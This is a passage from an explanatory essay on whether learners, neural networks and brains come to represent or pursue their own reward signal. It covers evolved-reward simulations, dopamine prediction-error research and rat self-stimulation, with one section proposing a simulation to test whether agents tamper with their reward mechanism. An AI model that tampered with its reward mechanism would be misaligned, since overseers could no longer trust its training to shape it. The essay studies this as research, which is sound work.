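The comparison between brain reward and loss has a weakness that affects both camps. In Byrnes's description of the brain, the learning system receives rewards while it is acting, along with sights and sounds. A network does not ordinarily receive its loss as an input. Instead, as in the single-parameter model, the training program computes the loss and uses it to change the parameters. Similarly, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward usually goes to the procedure that updates the policy (the part of the agent that chooses actions), while the policy's input describes only the situation.

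Byrnes makes a compatible point in his answer to CuriousApe11. A model trained on a reward function R need not have the goal of maximising R "or even know what R is". He presents this as an obvious truth about learning algorithms and accepts evolution as one of several examples.

A person also remains the same learner before and after a reward. She can notice that the first cigarette of the day makes her want a second, and arrange her life accordingly. A network has no comparable record of what it was like before its last update unless somebody puts one in its input. People's beliefs about what rewards them may show what a learner does when it can observe its signal arriving, but they don't show that a system will form such beliefs merely because a signal changed it.

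People seem barely to notice some of the signals that train their brains. Pope observes that brains constantly adjust to reduce errors in predicting what the eyes will see next, yet hardly anyone wants accurate visual prediction for its own sake or sits in a dark room to get it. He later admitted that he had overstated this, since some brain rewards may depend on predictability, and people can learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings if bad experiences tend to follow. His example still counts against a simple rule that brains pursue whatever trains them. It fits Yudkowsky's conclusion fairly well, and it comes from learning within a lifetime, where his critics say one should look.

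Networks can get information about their training signal in other ways. Some agents receive their last reward as an input. Many reinforcement-learning systems include a critic, which learns to predict future reward and may share parameters with the policy. A language model that writes a program and then receives a list of the tests it failed has information close to its score, and it may get another attempt before the trainers compute the reward.

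## Simulated creatures whose reward functions evolved

Nobody can experiment on human evolution, but a programmer can write selection, reward and learning for simulated creatures as separate pieces of code and inspect each one. Fitness and reward are then two different numbers, so the programmer can check which of them, if either, the learner represents.

### Inherited evaluations and learned actions

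In the classic experiment, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether simulated creatures could learn if natural selection were the only feedback anyone gave them. The creatures live on a grid with predators, walls, plants to eat and trees to hide in. Each has two small neural networks. The evaluation network takes in what the creature senses and outputs a number for how good its situation is. The action network uses the same input to choose one of four directions to move.

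According to *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993), the genes fix the evaluation network for life but set only the starting parameters of the action network, which learning changes at every step. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, with mutations, but nothing their parents learned. The program contains no formula for fitness. A creature can reproduce if it eats enough, but not if it starves or meets a predator.

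The reward is the change in evaluation from one step to the next. Suppose the evaluation network gives 0.4 when a plant is three squares away and 0.7 when it is two squares away. A step towards the plant then earns a reward of 0.3, and the creature becomes more likely to take that step again in a similar situation. Selection acts on the evaluations only through the behaviour the creature learns from them. A mutant whose evaluation network gives high numbers to predators learns just as efficiently, but it learns to approach predators and will probably leave no offspring.

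Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before dying out. Those that both evolved and learned lasted longest. Populations that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. The success of learning alone is a little surprising, since without inheritance nothing keeps the evaluations sound from one generation to the next.

The original paper included no code, learning rates or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for at most 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning survived 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone 1,015, and those with evolution alone 837. Evolution alone did worse than networks with fixed random parameters (905) and creatures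 that wandered at random (864). The original ranking of the three main conditions holds up, although 2,000 steps gives selection little time to work. Over that period the design of the action network mattered more than inheritance, since creatures that used a short list of adjustable if-then rules survived 1,149 steps with learning alone.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo formally describe each creature as maximising its expected survival time, but survival time does not appear in their learning rule. The rule strengthens the creature's last action if the creature's own evaluation has gone up, and weakens it if the evaluation has gone down. Readers can easily credit a learner with the goal its designers use to judge it, even when the same paper gives the equation for what it learns from.

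### When inherited behaviour took over from inherited goals

In early generations, the genes for evaluating food varied little across Ackley and Littman's population, while the genes for the starting action network varied a lot. Creatures had to learn to approach food, and they could do so only if they evaluated being near food as good. Later, the starting actions became uniform and the evaluations began to vary, because creatures now approached food from birth and depended less on an evaluation to teach them to.

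Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps selection to build in behaviour that creatures at first had to learn. Mitchell and Forrest illustrate the effect with a simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. A network has 20 connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting them is useful. Genes fix some connections and leave others open, and the network gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. A network with ten correct connections and ten open ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, and so about a 62% chance of succeeding at some point in its life. Without guessing, it would be no fitter than a network with every connection wrong. Because guessing makes such partly correct networks fitter, selection can favour them, and over the generations correct fixed connections replace many of the open ones.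 In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, selection produced fully correct networks only when the networks could learn.

This also has a drawback, which Ackley and Littman called shielding. Once the inherited actions are good enough, selection no longer weeds out bad evaluations, so a population can do well while its inherited goals deteriorate. Anyone who examined the evaluation networks at that stage to learn what the creatures had evolved to do could be badly misled. A reward system can therefore drift away from fitness even when the environment hasn't changed, unlike in Yudkowsky's examples of ice cream and contraception. The strength of the effect is unclear. Mitchell and Forrest noted that nobody had fully analysed the change in the food genes, and the effects appeared in runs of more than 3 million steps, far longer than those in the 2026 reconstruction.

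### What makes a reward function the best one

Ackley and Littman let evaluations evolve but had no general account of what would make one good. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, supplied a definition. In symbols, it is:

r⋆ = the r in R that maximises E[F(h(A, r, M))]

A is a learning agent, and R is the set of reward functions under consideration. Each reward function r in R assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. M is an environment drawn at random from a range of environments. The history h(A, r, M) is everything that happens during A's life in M as it learns from r. F gives that history a fitness score, and E takes the average over many lives. The best reward function, r⋆, is the one whose learners have the highest average fitness, and the definition does not require it to resemble F.

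For example, suppose an agent gains one point of fitness for each step on which it isn't hungry. One candidate reward function, "food only", gives a reward of 1 on those steps and 0 on all others. Two agents learn from it in different environments. Out of 100 steps, one agent isn't hungry on 4 and the other isn't hungry on 6, so their average fitness and average total reward are both 5.

Another candidate, "food and thirst", gives a reward of 0.5 on each step when the agent is not hungry, −0.01 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 when it is both hungry and thirsty. Two agents learn from this reward function. They spend 8 and 12 steps not hungry, 50 steps each hungry but not thirsty, and the rest hungry and thirsty. The first receives a total reward of 4 − 0.5 − 2.1 = 1.4, and the second 6 − 0.5 − 1.9 = 3.6. Their average reward is 2.5 and their average fitness is 10. "Food and thirst"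 is the better reward function by Singh and colleagues' definition, although its agents receive half as much reward.

The agents themselves never make this comparison. They use Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, predicting the reward that will follow, with later reward counting for less. After each step the agent revises one prediction:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × best Q in the next state]

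Here α is the step size and γ, which Singh and colleagues set at 0.99, is the discount on later reward. An agent that learns from "food and thirst" might drink while hungry and thirsty, and receive a reward of −0.05. If α is 0.1, the old prediction is 0 and the best prediction in the next state is 0.2, the new prediction is 0.1 × (−0.05 + 0.99 × 0.2) = 0.0148. The calculation doesn't use fitness, so if the experimenter started awarding fitness for drinking instead of eating halfway through the agent's life, the switch would not change any prediction. An agent that learns from "food only" does in effect predict its future fitness, but only because the experimenter made its reward equal to fitness.

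### Hungry and thirsty agents

Singh and colleagues tested the definition on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary between environments. Eating relieves hunger for one step, which earns one point of fitness. Drinking earns none, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each agent lives for 75,000 steps.

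They tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. They tried every function in the set and did not evolve a population, despite the evolutionary language. The best one was as follows.

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
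| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The important difference is between the first two rows. Neither state adds to fitness, but the reward is 0.04 higher when the agent isn't thirsty. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst, and performance peaked at a penalty of about 0.04. Some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that agents drank a great deal and didn't eat often enough.

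An agent with unlimited time should learn to drink even if only eating brought reward, because drinking makes eating possible. The thirst penalty helps because the agent's life is finite and it has learned nothing at the start. Negative rewards can help for a similar reason. The agent's reward predictions all start near zero, so an action that leads to a small negative reward soon has a lower predicted value than an untried one, which makes the agent explore. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the simplest fitness-based reward, which gives zero for hungry steps, did so badly.

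Turner argued that people don't want fitness itself because genes cannot attach reward to a concept the brain has yet to learn. That obstacle was absent in this experiment, where one of the available reward functions simply rewarded fitness, yet another one did better. This fits Yudkowsky's premise that a search for high scores tends to find solutions that don't aim at the score. His critics would also expect it, because the gap is between fitness and reward and appears before the agent has learned anything. The best reward function did stay close to fitness, giving positive rewards only for steps that increased it.

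### Opening boxes before there was any food

A second experiment moved reward further from fitness. The grid now held two boxes, and the agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not earn any fitness during that time.

Singh and colleagues searched about 54,000 reward functions. The best one for these lives gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box briefly reduced the penalty even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes during the half of their lives without food, and they ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening when food appeared.

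The successful agent kept opening empty boxes for half its life. This was similar to a squirrel burying nuts, except that the agent had to learn to do this. An observer who stopped watching at step 10,000 would have seen no benefit from the habit.

But a reward that departs from fitness doesn't always produce behaviour that does. Suppose that thirst stopped preventing agents from eating in the earlier experiment. Singh and colleagues didn't test this, but the table suggests that an agent that kept learning would have good reason to stay by the food, because a step without hunger earns a reward of 1.0 even when the agent is thirsty, and going to the water reduces the penalty by only 0.04 a step. The thirst penalty would be outdated but almost harmless. Whether an outdated reward does harm depends on its size relative to the others and on whether the agent is still learning.

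### Evolving the learner instead of the reward

Selection can also act on what a learner starts with, or on its method of learning. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, trained each network briefly by gradient descent, scored the result, and bred the next generation from the parameters the best networks had before training. On a task of matching items such as animals and plants to their attributes, 4,000 generations of this did not improve the networks' performance before training. But the evolved networks mastered the task in 148 passes through the training data, compared with 1,597 for networks that hadn't evolved.

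On a second task, balancing a pole, the evolved networks also performed no better than untrained ones, although their choices between left and right matched those of successful networks more often than expected by chance. In its assessment, the journal eLife called the study's evidence incomplete. The experimenters chose the loss and the reward themselves, so the study examines how selection prepares a network to learn but does not show what goals such a network would develop.

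In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, the philosopher Daniel Grimmer gives a mathematical account that helps to explain why selection might favour fast learners. He shows that, under certain assumptions, a lineage shaped by mutation and selection moves like a noisy version of gradient ascent, the uphill counterpart of gradient descent, on the logarithm of fitness. He then supposes that every failure in childhood carries some risk of death. A child that survives three challenges with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1 has a 45% chance of growing up, while one that survives each with probability 0.8 has a 51% chance, although it never becomes as skilled. This kind of selection favours competence throughout childhood over final skill.

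In Grimmer's framework, both the starting parameters and the learning rule can evolve, so a simulation could produce innate knowledge, general-purpose learning or a mixture, depending on which leaves more survivors. This would be a fairer way to study the dispute between nativists and their opponents than writing the answer into the code. He also points out that a learning rule can be just a procedure for changing parameters when new data arrive, with no objective, in which case there may be no inner goal for the learner to represent.

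### Learners with no idea of their reward

The two classic programs have the same two levels, but they differ in whether the learner represents its reward. Singh and colleagues' agents predict reward and usually choose the action with the highest prediction, so in a thin sense they both model and pursue it. Ackley and Littman's creatures contain the source of their reward, the evaluation network, but their action network doesn't use it when choosing a move. They act on habits that reward has shaped. In each case, the programmers' choice of learning algorithm determined whether the learner would represent its reward.

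Neither kind of creature could form a concept of its own reward. In the hunger and thirst experiment, the state consists of the agent's position, hunger and thirst, which gives 36 × 2 × 2 = 144 possible states. With six actions available in each state, everything the agent learns fits in a table of 864 predictions of reward. The table contains no information about where reward comes from or what might change it. Ackley and Littman's creatures are similarly limited. In the 2026 reconstruction, their neural action network has 28 inputs, two outputs and no layers in between.

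The simulations can't distinguish an agent that wants the things its reward function favours, such as food, water or an opened box, from one that wants reward and has learned that those things provide it. The two would behave differently only if the agent could raise its reward without getting those things, for instance by tampering with the reward function, and no action on the grid allows that. Singh and colleagues emphasise that an animal's rewards arise inside its own body, for example in its dopamine system, and they count such systems as part of the learner's environment. But their agents cannot observe or alter the mechanism that produces their rewards. A simulation to test for wireheading would need a learner with some information about its reward mechanism and at least one action that could interfere with it.

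## The brain's reward signal as something the brain predicts

Singh and colleagues' agents predicted reward because their programmers gave them an algorithm that predicts it. Nobody chose the learning algorithm in an animal's brain, so researchers have to work it out from recordings and experiments. The reply to Yudkowsky depends on the factual claim that brains model their reward signal and sometimes pursue it. Neuroscientists have tested the first half of that claim for about thirty years, mostly by studying the cells that release dopamine, a chemical that affects how connections between neurons change.

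### Learning from successive predictions

The usual account of these cells comes from temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict. The learner gives every situation a value, which is its estimate of the reward still to come. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the true value at time t as:

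V(t) = E[r(t) + γ × r(t + 1) + γ² × r(t + 2) + …]

Here r is the reward at each moment, E takes the average over what might happen, and γ is again the discount on later reward. A learner that waited for all the rewards before correcting its estimate would have to remember every situation that led up to them. Temporal-difference learning avoids this by comparing estimates at neighbouring moments. If the estimates are right, the value now equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next moment. The prediction error, δ, is the amount by which the two sides fail to match:

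δ(t) = r(t) + γ × V(t + 1) − V(t)

The learner then adds a fraction α of this error to its estimate V(t). *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* gives the intuition that if value suddenly rises, and the rise was predictable, the situations before it should have been assigned a higher value.

Suppose juice worth a reward of 1 always follows a tone, α is 0.1, and γ is 1, so there is no discounting. The tone's value starts at 0. The first drop of juice produces an error of 1, and the tone's value rises to 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.9 and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after ten trials the tone's value is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and the next drop of juice produces an error of about 0.35. The tone now produces an error of about 0.65 itself, because it comes when the learner expects nothing. If the juice then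 fails to arrive, the error at that moment is about −0.65.

Unlike the single-parameter network, which didn't need to predict its loss, a temporal-difference learner has to predict reward, because that prediction is one of the terms in the error that trains it. If brains learn this way, they model reward as part of learning, regardless of what the animal wants or understands.

### Recordings from monkeys

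Schultz's group recorded single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Most of the neurons (55 to 80%) fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or got a little fruit juice in its mouth, but not when it felt a puff of air on its hand or tasted salt water. In one task, the monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice.

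When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its resting rate exactly when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. The neurons had nothing to react to at that moment, so the monkey's brain must have carried information about when reward was due. When the experimenters gave the juice half a second early or late, the neurons again fired a burst when it arrived.

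These are the errors in the worked example: positive at an unexpected reward, later positive at the cue, and negative when an expected reward is missing. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* points out that an experimenter who knows the reward and measures the dopamine response can also use the equation backwards to infer the prediction. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, monkeys' dopamine neurons in a later task with several steps closely followed the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the predicted sum.

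Individual neurons fit this pattern less closely. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a 2024 study of rats, only 13 of 44 reward-responsive neurons fired significantly more when a reward was unexpected, and only 7 fired significantly less when an expected reward was missing. Those tests compared only five early trials with five late ones, so they could easily have missed small changes. The average over all the neurons did change in the expected directions.

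### Making rats learn by stimulating dopamine neurons

Recordings can't show whether a burst of dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it, but experimenters can test this using a phenomenon called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light means food, and a sound is then added to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound, even though food follows it every time. The light already predicts the food, so there is no prediction error to learn from. If dopamine acts as that error signal, an artificial burst when the food arrives should make the rat learn about the sound.

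In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tried this with rats whose dopamine neurons fire when light shines on them through an implanted fibre. The rats learned that a sound meant sugar water. The experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound and stimulated the neurons for one second each time a rat received the sugar water. When the visual cue later came on alone, these rats sought sugar water more than rats whose neurons didn't respond to light and rats that had received the same stimulation between trials. The difference was clear on the first test trial, but over all three trials it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

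In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with plain water. Rats normally lose interest quickly, but those that received stimulation along with the water kept coming to the port. The next day, without stimulation, they still went there sooner than the others. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) cites studies that did the reverse, in which briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

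The stimulation doesn't seem to have made the sugar nicer, which would have been a real improvement for the rats to learn about. Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally and stimulated the neurons while the rats drank one of them. The rats' preference didn't change. In the equation, the experimenters seem to have altered δ without altering r.

### Where the brain keeps its predictions

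If dopamine neurons signal an error in predicting reward, the brain must hold the prediction somewhere. *Importance of prefrontal meta control in human-like reinforcement learning* lists many regions where researchers have found activity that varies with value, including the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the striatum, a large structure deep in the brain to which many dopamine neurons connect.

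The striatum looks rather like the learning systems engineers build. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* describes striatal neurons that receive information about the situation from the cortex. Neurons in the lower part, the ventral striatum, help predict value, and those in the upper part, the dorsal striatum, help select actions. Dopamine affects how the connections onto these neurons change. In reinforcement-learning terms, the ventral striatum would be the critic and the dorsal striatum part of the policy. The match is imperfect because a simple reinforcement-learning model does not explain well why two classes of striatal neurons with opposite effects on action tend to be active at the same time.

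Some evidence about the orbitofrontal cortex comes from sensory preconditioning. A rat first experiences a neutral cue, A, followed by another neutral cue, B. Later, food follows B. The experimenter then presents A, which has never come before food. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons responded to such cues. A learner that only stored values from its own experience of reward would expect nothing after A, because neither cue had any value when the two were paired. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, likewise found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reflected the value a rat could infer for A, and that orbitofrontal activity supported this. So rats'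 predictions of reward draw on knowledge of how events are connected as well as on values built up one trial at a time.

### What else dopamine might signal

Few neuroscientists doubt that dopamine activity often resembles a reward prediction error, but they disagree about whether it is one and, if so, what kind.

One family of proposals keeps the prediction error but has the learner estimate the probabilities of all possible rewards instead of only their average. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes this approach, called distributional learning. Different learning rates for good and bad surprises can produce such estimates. Suppose a cue brings a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A unit that adjusts equally to both outcomes settles around 0.5. A unit that adjusts three times as strongly to good surprises as to bad ones settles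 around 0.75, where the pushes up and down balance, and one with the opposite bias settles around 0.25. If the cue always brought a reward of 0.5, all three would settle at 0.5, so the spread of their values distinguishes a gamble from a certain reward. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* models the striatum this way, with one set of values in each of its two main classes of neurons. A brain that worked like this would have a more detailed model of reward than the original theory requires.

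In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) make the more radical proposal that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times and sugar follows every time, but the mouse also gets 100 drops of sugar without any tone. The forward probability, that sugar follows a tone, is 1, while the backward probability, that a tone came before a drop of sugar, is 0.5. In their algorithm, the animal measures how much more often the cue precedes reward than it would by chance, then converts the backward probability into the forward one with Bayes' rule. Here it would multiply 0.5 by the number of drops and divide by the number of tones: 0.5 × 200 / 100 = 1.

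The two theories make the same predictions about blocking and most other classic results, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. Five of the tests illustrate the dispute.

| What the mice experienced | Expected from a temporal-difference error | Expected from looking back | What dopamine did |
|---|---|---|---|
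| Sugar at random times, with no cue | Response to sugar shrinks slightly | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| Delay from cue to sugar lengthened from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to cue falls | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Cue without sugar, until mice stopped licking | Response to cue falls to zero | Response persists | Persisted |
| Extra sugar between trials | No change, if learning covers only the trials | Response to cue falls quickly | Fell faster than when sugar stopped |
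| One cue, then a second cue, then sugar | Response to second cue develops first | Both develop together, then diverge | Developed together, then diverged |

The worked example explains the expectation in the last row. If a light comes before the tone, the light can gain value only after the tone has gained some. After ten trials, the tone's value would be about 0.65 and the light's about 0.26.

Jeong and colleagues found every result more consistent with their account than with temporal-difference learning. But temporal-difference learning needs some assumption about how the animal divides time into situations, and they acknowledge that an untried assumption might fit their data. They count this flexibility against the theory because it makes the theory hard to refute. They also measured dopamine in only one region, although they chose the one with the best evidence for reward prediction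 errors.

A second challenge concerns the learning rate, α. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice the same pairing of tone and sugar at intervals of either 60 or 600 seconds. Mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn at the short interval and 8.8 at the long one, so both groups learned in roughly an hour and a half of training. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. With a fixed α of 0.1, ten pairings would raise the tone's value to 0.65 whatever the interval. The standard theory could let α increase with the interval, but it doesn't explain why the increase should be proportional. An algorithm that learns by working backward from each reward does predict the pattern. Burke and Jeong worked in the same laboratory, so confirmation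 from other laboratories would help.

Other researchers still favour prediction errors. Qian and colleagues designed a task to distinguish forward prediction from retrospective learning. They found that extra rewards weakened a cue's association with reward more when no cue announced them than when a second cue did, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as one. If so, some version of the cue still preceded every announced reward and protected the association. Among other theories, *The phantastic organ* proposes that dopamine reflects confidence in a plan. This confidence would rise after an unexpected reward, so the signal would look much like a prediction error. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference theory considerably or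 to abandon it.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect whether brains model reward. An animal that looks back from rewards to their causes can still predict rewards, as its licking before the sugar arrives shows. If Jeong and colleagues are right, though, the argument that the error signal requires a forward prediction of value would be weaker, because their algorithm produces the signal without one.

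### Amounts, causes and mechanisms

"Modelling reward" can mean predicting how much reward is coming, knowing which events bring it, or having a concept of the mechanism that produces it. The evidence for these varies widely between species.

Predicting the amount of reward may take only one number for each situation, and even insects seem to do it. Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, report blocking in crickets that learned to associate a smell with water. Blocking alone could have other explanations, such as competition between cues, but another of their experiments favoured prediction errors. The monkey recordings are direct evidence of predicted amounts and times, and Dudhabhate and Costa count the rodent and human findings among the many replications. Schultz and colleagues also mention people playing a card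 game, whose skin responses came to predict which decks were good or bad.

An animal could make accurate predictions of this kind without knowing what it was about to receive. The monkeys' bursts for apple and juice looked the same, and Schultz and colleagues noted that an animal guided only by such a signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They supposed that other parts of the brain identify the reward.

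Rats know which events bring which rewards. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) paired two cues with different foods, then also gave the rats one of the foods for free. The rats became less inclined to approach after the cue for that food, but not after the other cue. If each cue had carried only a number for expected reward, the free food should have affected both cues alike. Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons can also respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) found that groups of these neurons carry information about what the change was. People also know which events bring which rewards, and can usually put this knowledge into words.

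Only people have a concept of the brain's reward mechanism, and most people's is sketchy. Walker, in *Memory and the Brain*, quotes Schultz describing dopamine neurons as "little devils in our brain that drive us towards more rewards". Schultz knows far more about his reward circuitry than a monkey does about its own, but he learned it by recording from neurons and reading other people's work, much as biologists learned about fitness. His brain had been computing something like prediction errors since infancy, but he learned nothing about dopamine from that. A rat that presses a lever for electrical brain stimulation may know that the lever brings reward without knowing that it has a brain.

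The reply to Yudkowsky is therefore right that reward differs from fitness. Brains seem to have inherited machinery for predicting reward and none for predicting their own reproductive success. But item 16 concerns an explicit representation of the loss function, and the closest counterpart in an animal is the rule by which its circuits turn events into rewards. A learned value only summarises the rewards this rule has produced so far, and it covers only situations the animal has met or can connect with ones it has met. Someone who has never tasted a particular fruit can only guess from similar fruits whether it will be rewarding, even though their taste receptors and reward circuits will determine the answer. Most animals predict the output of their reward function rather well, but Byrnes's remark that a system need not know the reward function it was trained on still applies to them.

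### Learning from errors that aren't about reward

The brain also learns from many errors that have no obvious connection to reward. Dudhabhate and Costa mention prediction errors that shape perception and others that correct movements. A person who reaches for a cup and misses slightly will reach better next time, even if the cup is empty. So it is fair to object that reward is only one of the brain's training signals, and perhaps not the one behind most changes in its connections. The objection doesn't refute the comparison that Byrnes, Turner and Pope make, because they accept that brains learn from predicting sensations as well as from reward. But it does make it harder to say whether brains represent their training signal, since a brain might model one signal and not another.

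A brain that learns from its errors in visual prediction acquires a model of what it will see, but it would need another system to predict how large those errors will be. Similarly, the critic learns to predict reward rather than its own errors. But reward also trains the animal's actions, so when the ventral striatum predicts reward, one part of the brain is predicting a signal that trains another part.

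These signals are less distinct than they used to look, because dopamine seems to respond to both. Costa and colleagues measured dopamine in rats learning that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to food. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsomedial striatum tracked errors in predicting the cues. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new, unimportant stimuli triggered dopamine release in mice, and that this release declined as the mice got used to them. Using light to raise or lower the release changed how readily the mice later learned about the stimuli.

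Stimulation experiments also suggest a broader role for dopamine. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, triggered bursts of dopamine while rats were learning which events followed which cues, sometimes with food and sometimes without. The rats learned to connect the cues with the events that followed, but the cues gained no value of their own, which they should have if a burst simply added value to whatever came before it. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave rats the reward first and the cue afterwards. Silencing dopamine neurons between the two prevented the rats from learning how they were related, and Seitz and colleagues similarly concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal.

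If they are right, Steinberg's rats may have learned that the visual cue went with sugar without the cue itself becoming more valuable to them. The dopamine would have trained the rats' model of the world, and they would have sought the sugar because they already liked it. On this interpretation, a burst of dopamine does not correspond well to reward as the reply uses the term, because it can teach an animal about the world without changing what the animal wants.

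## Rats, patients and drug users who pursued reward directly

A monkey whose neurons predict juice may still want only the juice. To test whether an animal will pursue the reward signal itself, an experimenter has to offer the signal without the juice. Psychologists learned to do this in the 1950s by running a small current into an animal's brain.

### A pedal wired to the brain

*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that James Olds noticed a rat returning repeatedly to the part of an open field where it had received stimulation deep in its brain. Olds and Milner then gave rats a lever that switched on the current (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, 1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour, and the experimenters compared how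 much of each period a rat spent pressing it. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus, stimulated themselves regularly for as long as they could. At some other sites rats avoided the current, and at many it made no difference.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports that a rat receiving no current stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the box's only opening, and about five times an hour or less after that. With current at a rewarding site, it pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. Rats with electrodes at the back of the hypothalamus often reached 5,000 presses an hour.

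Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze to test whether the rats expected a reward, because in a small box the current might have set off a compulsion to press without any expectation. On the first run of each day, before any stimulation that day, the rats took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They evidently expected to find something at the end of the maze, and pursuing a signal requires such an expectation.

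He also made rats cross an electrified grid to get a few more stimulations. Well-fed rats endured a more painful shock for the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. But rats with electrodes further forward in the brain seemed to get enough. One pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for an hour or the whole day.

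The most quoted result is that rats will starve for stimulation. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one lever for food and another for brain stimulation, for a limited time each day. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that time on stimulation that they starved. The sessions were their only chance to eat. Rats that could eat later would not have had to give up food for stimulation, so the result shows how strong the attraction is at a given moment, but is weaker evidence of how a rat would live with a lever always in reach.

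It is also hard to say what the rats wanted. The electrode excites thousands of cells of different types, some of which normally respond to food. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every animal that ate when the current came on also stimulated itself at a high rate, and hunger often increased that rate. To such a rat, the current may have been more like a very good meal than like reward in the abstract. Either way, the rat was wireheading, because it obtained reward by acting on the reward mechanism.

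### Mice that kept pressing through shocks

Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, avoided stimulating many kinds of cell at once by using mice whose dopamine neurons, like those of Steinberg's rats, fire in response to light. The mice could switch on the light by pressing a lever, and all of them learned to do so. When the experimenters added electric shocks to the feet, about 60% of the mice carried on pressing and the other 40% largely gave up.

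The mice were genetically very similar and had been through the same training, so neither factor easily explains why some kept pressing despite the shocks and others gave up. In the mice that persisted, connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum had become stronger. When Pascoli and colleagues strengthened the same connections in mice that had given up, they began to press despite the shocks, and weakening the connections had the opposite effect. So a brain can learn to seek its own dopamine signal and still stop when doing so brings shocks, and whether it stops depends partly on circuits outside the dopamine system.

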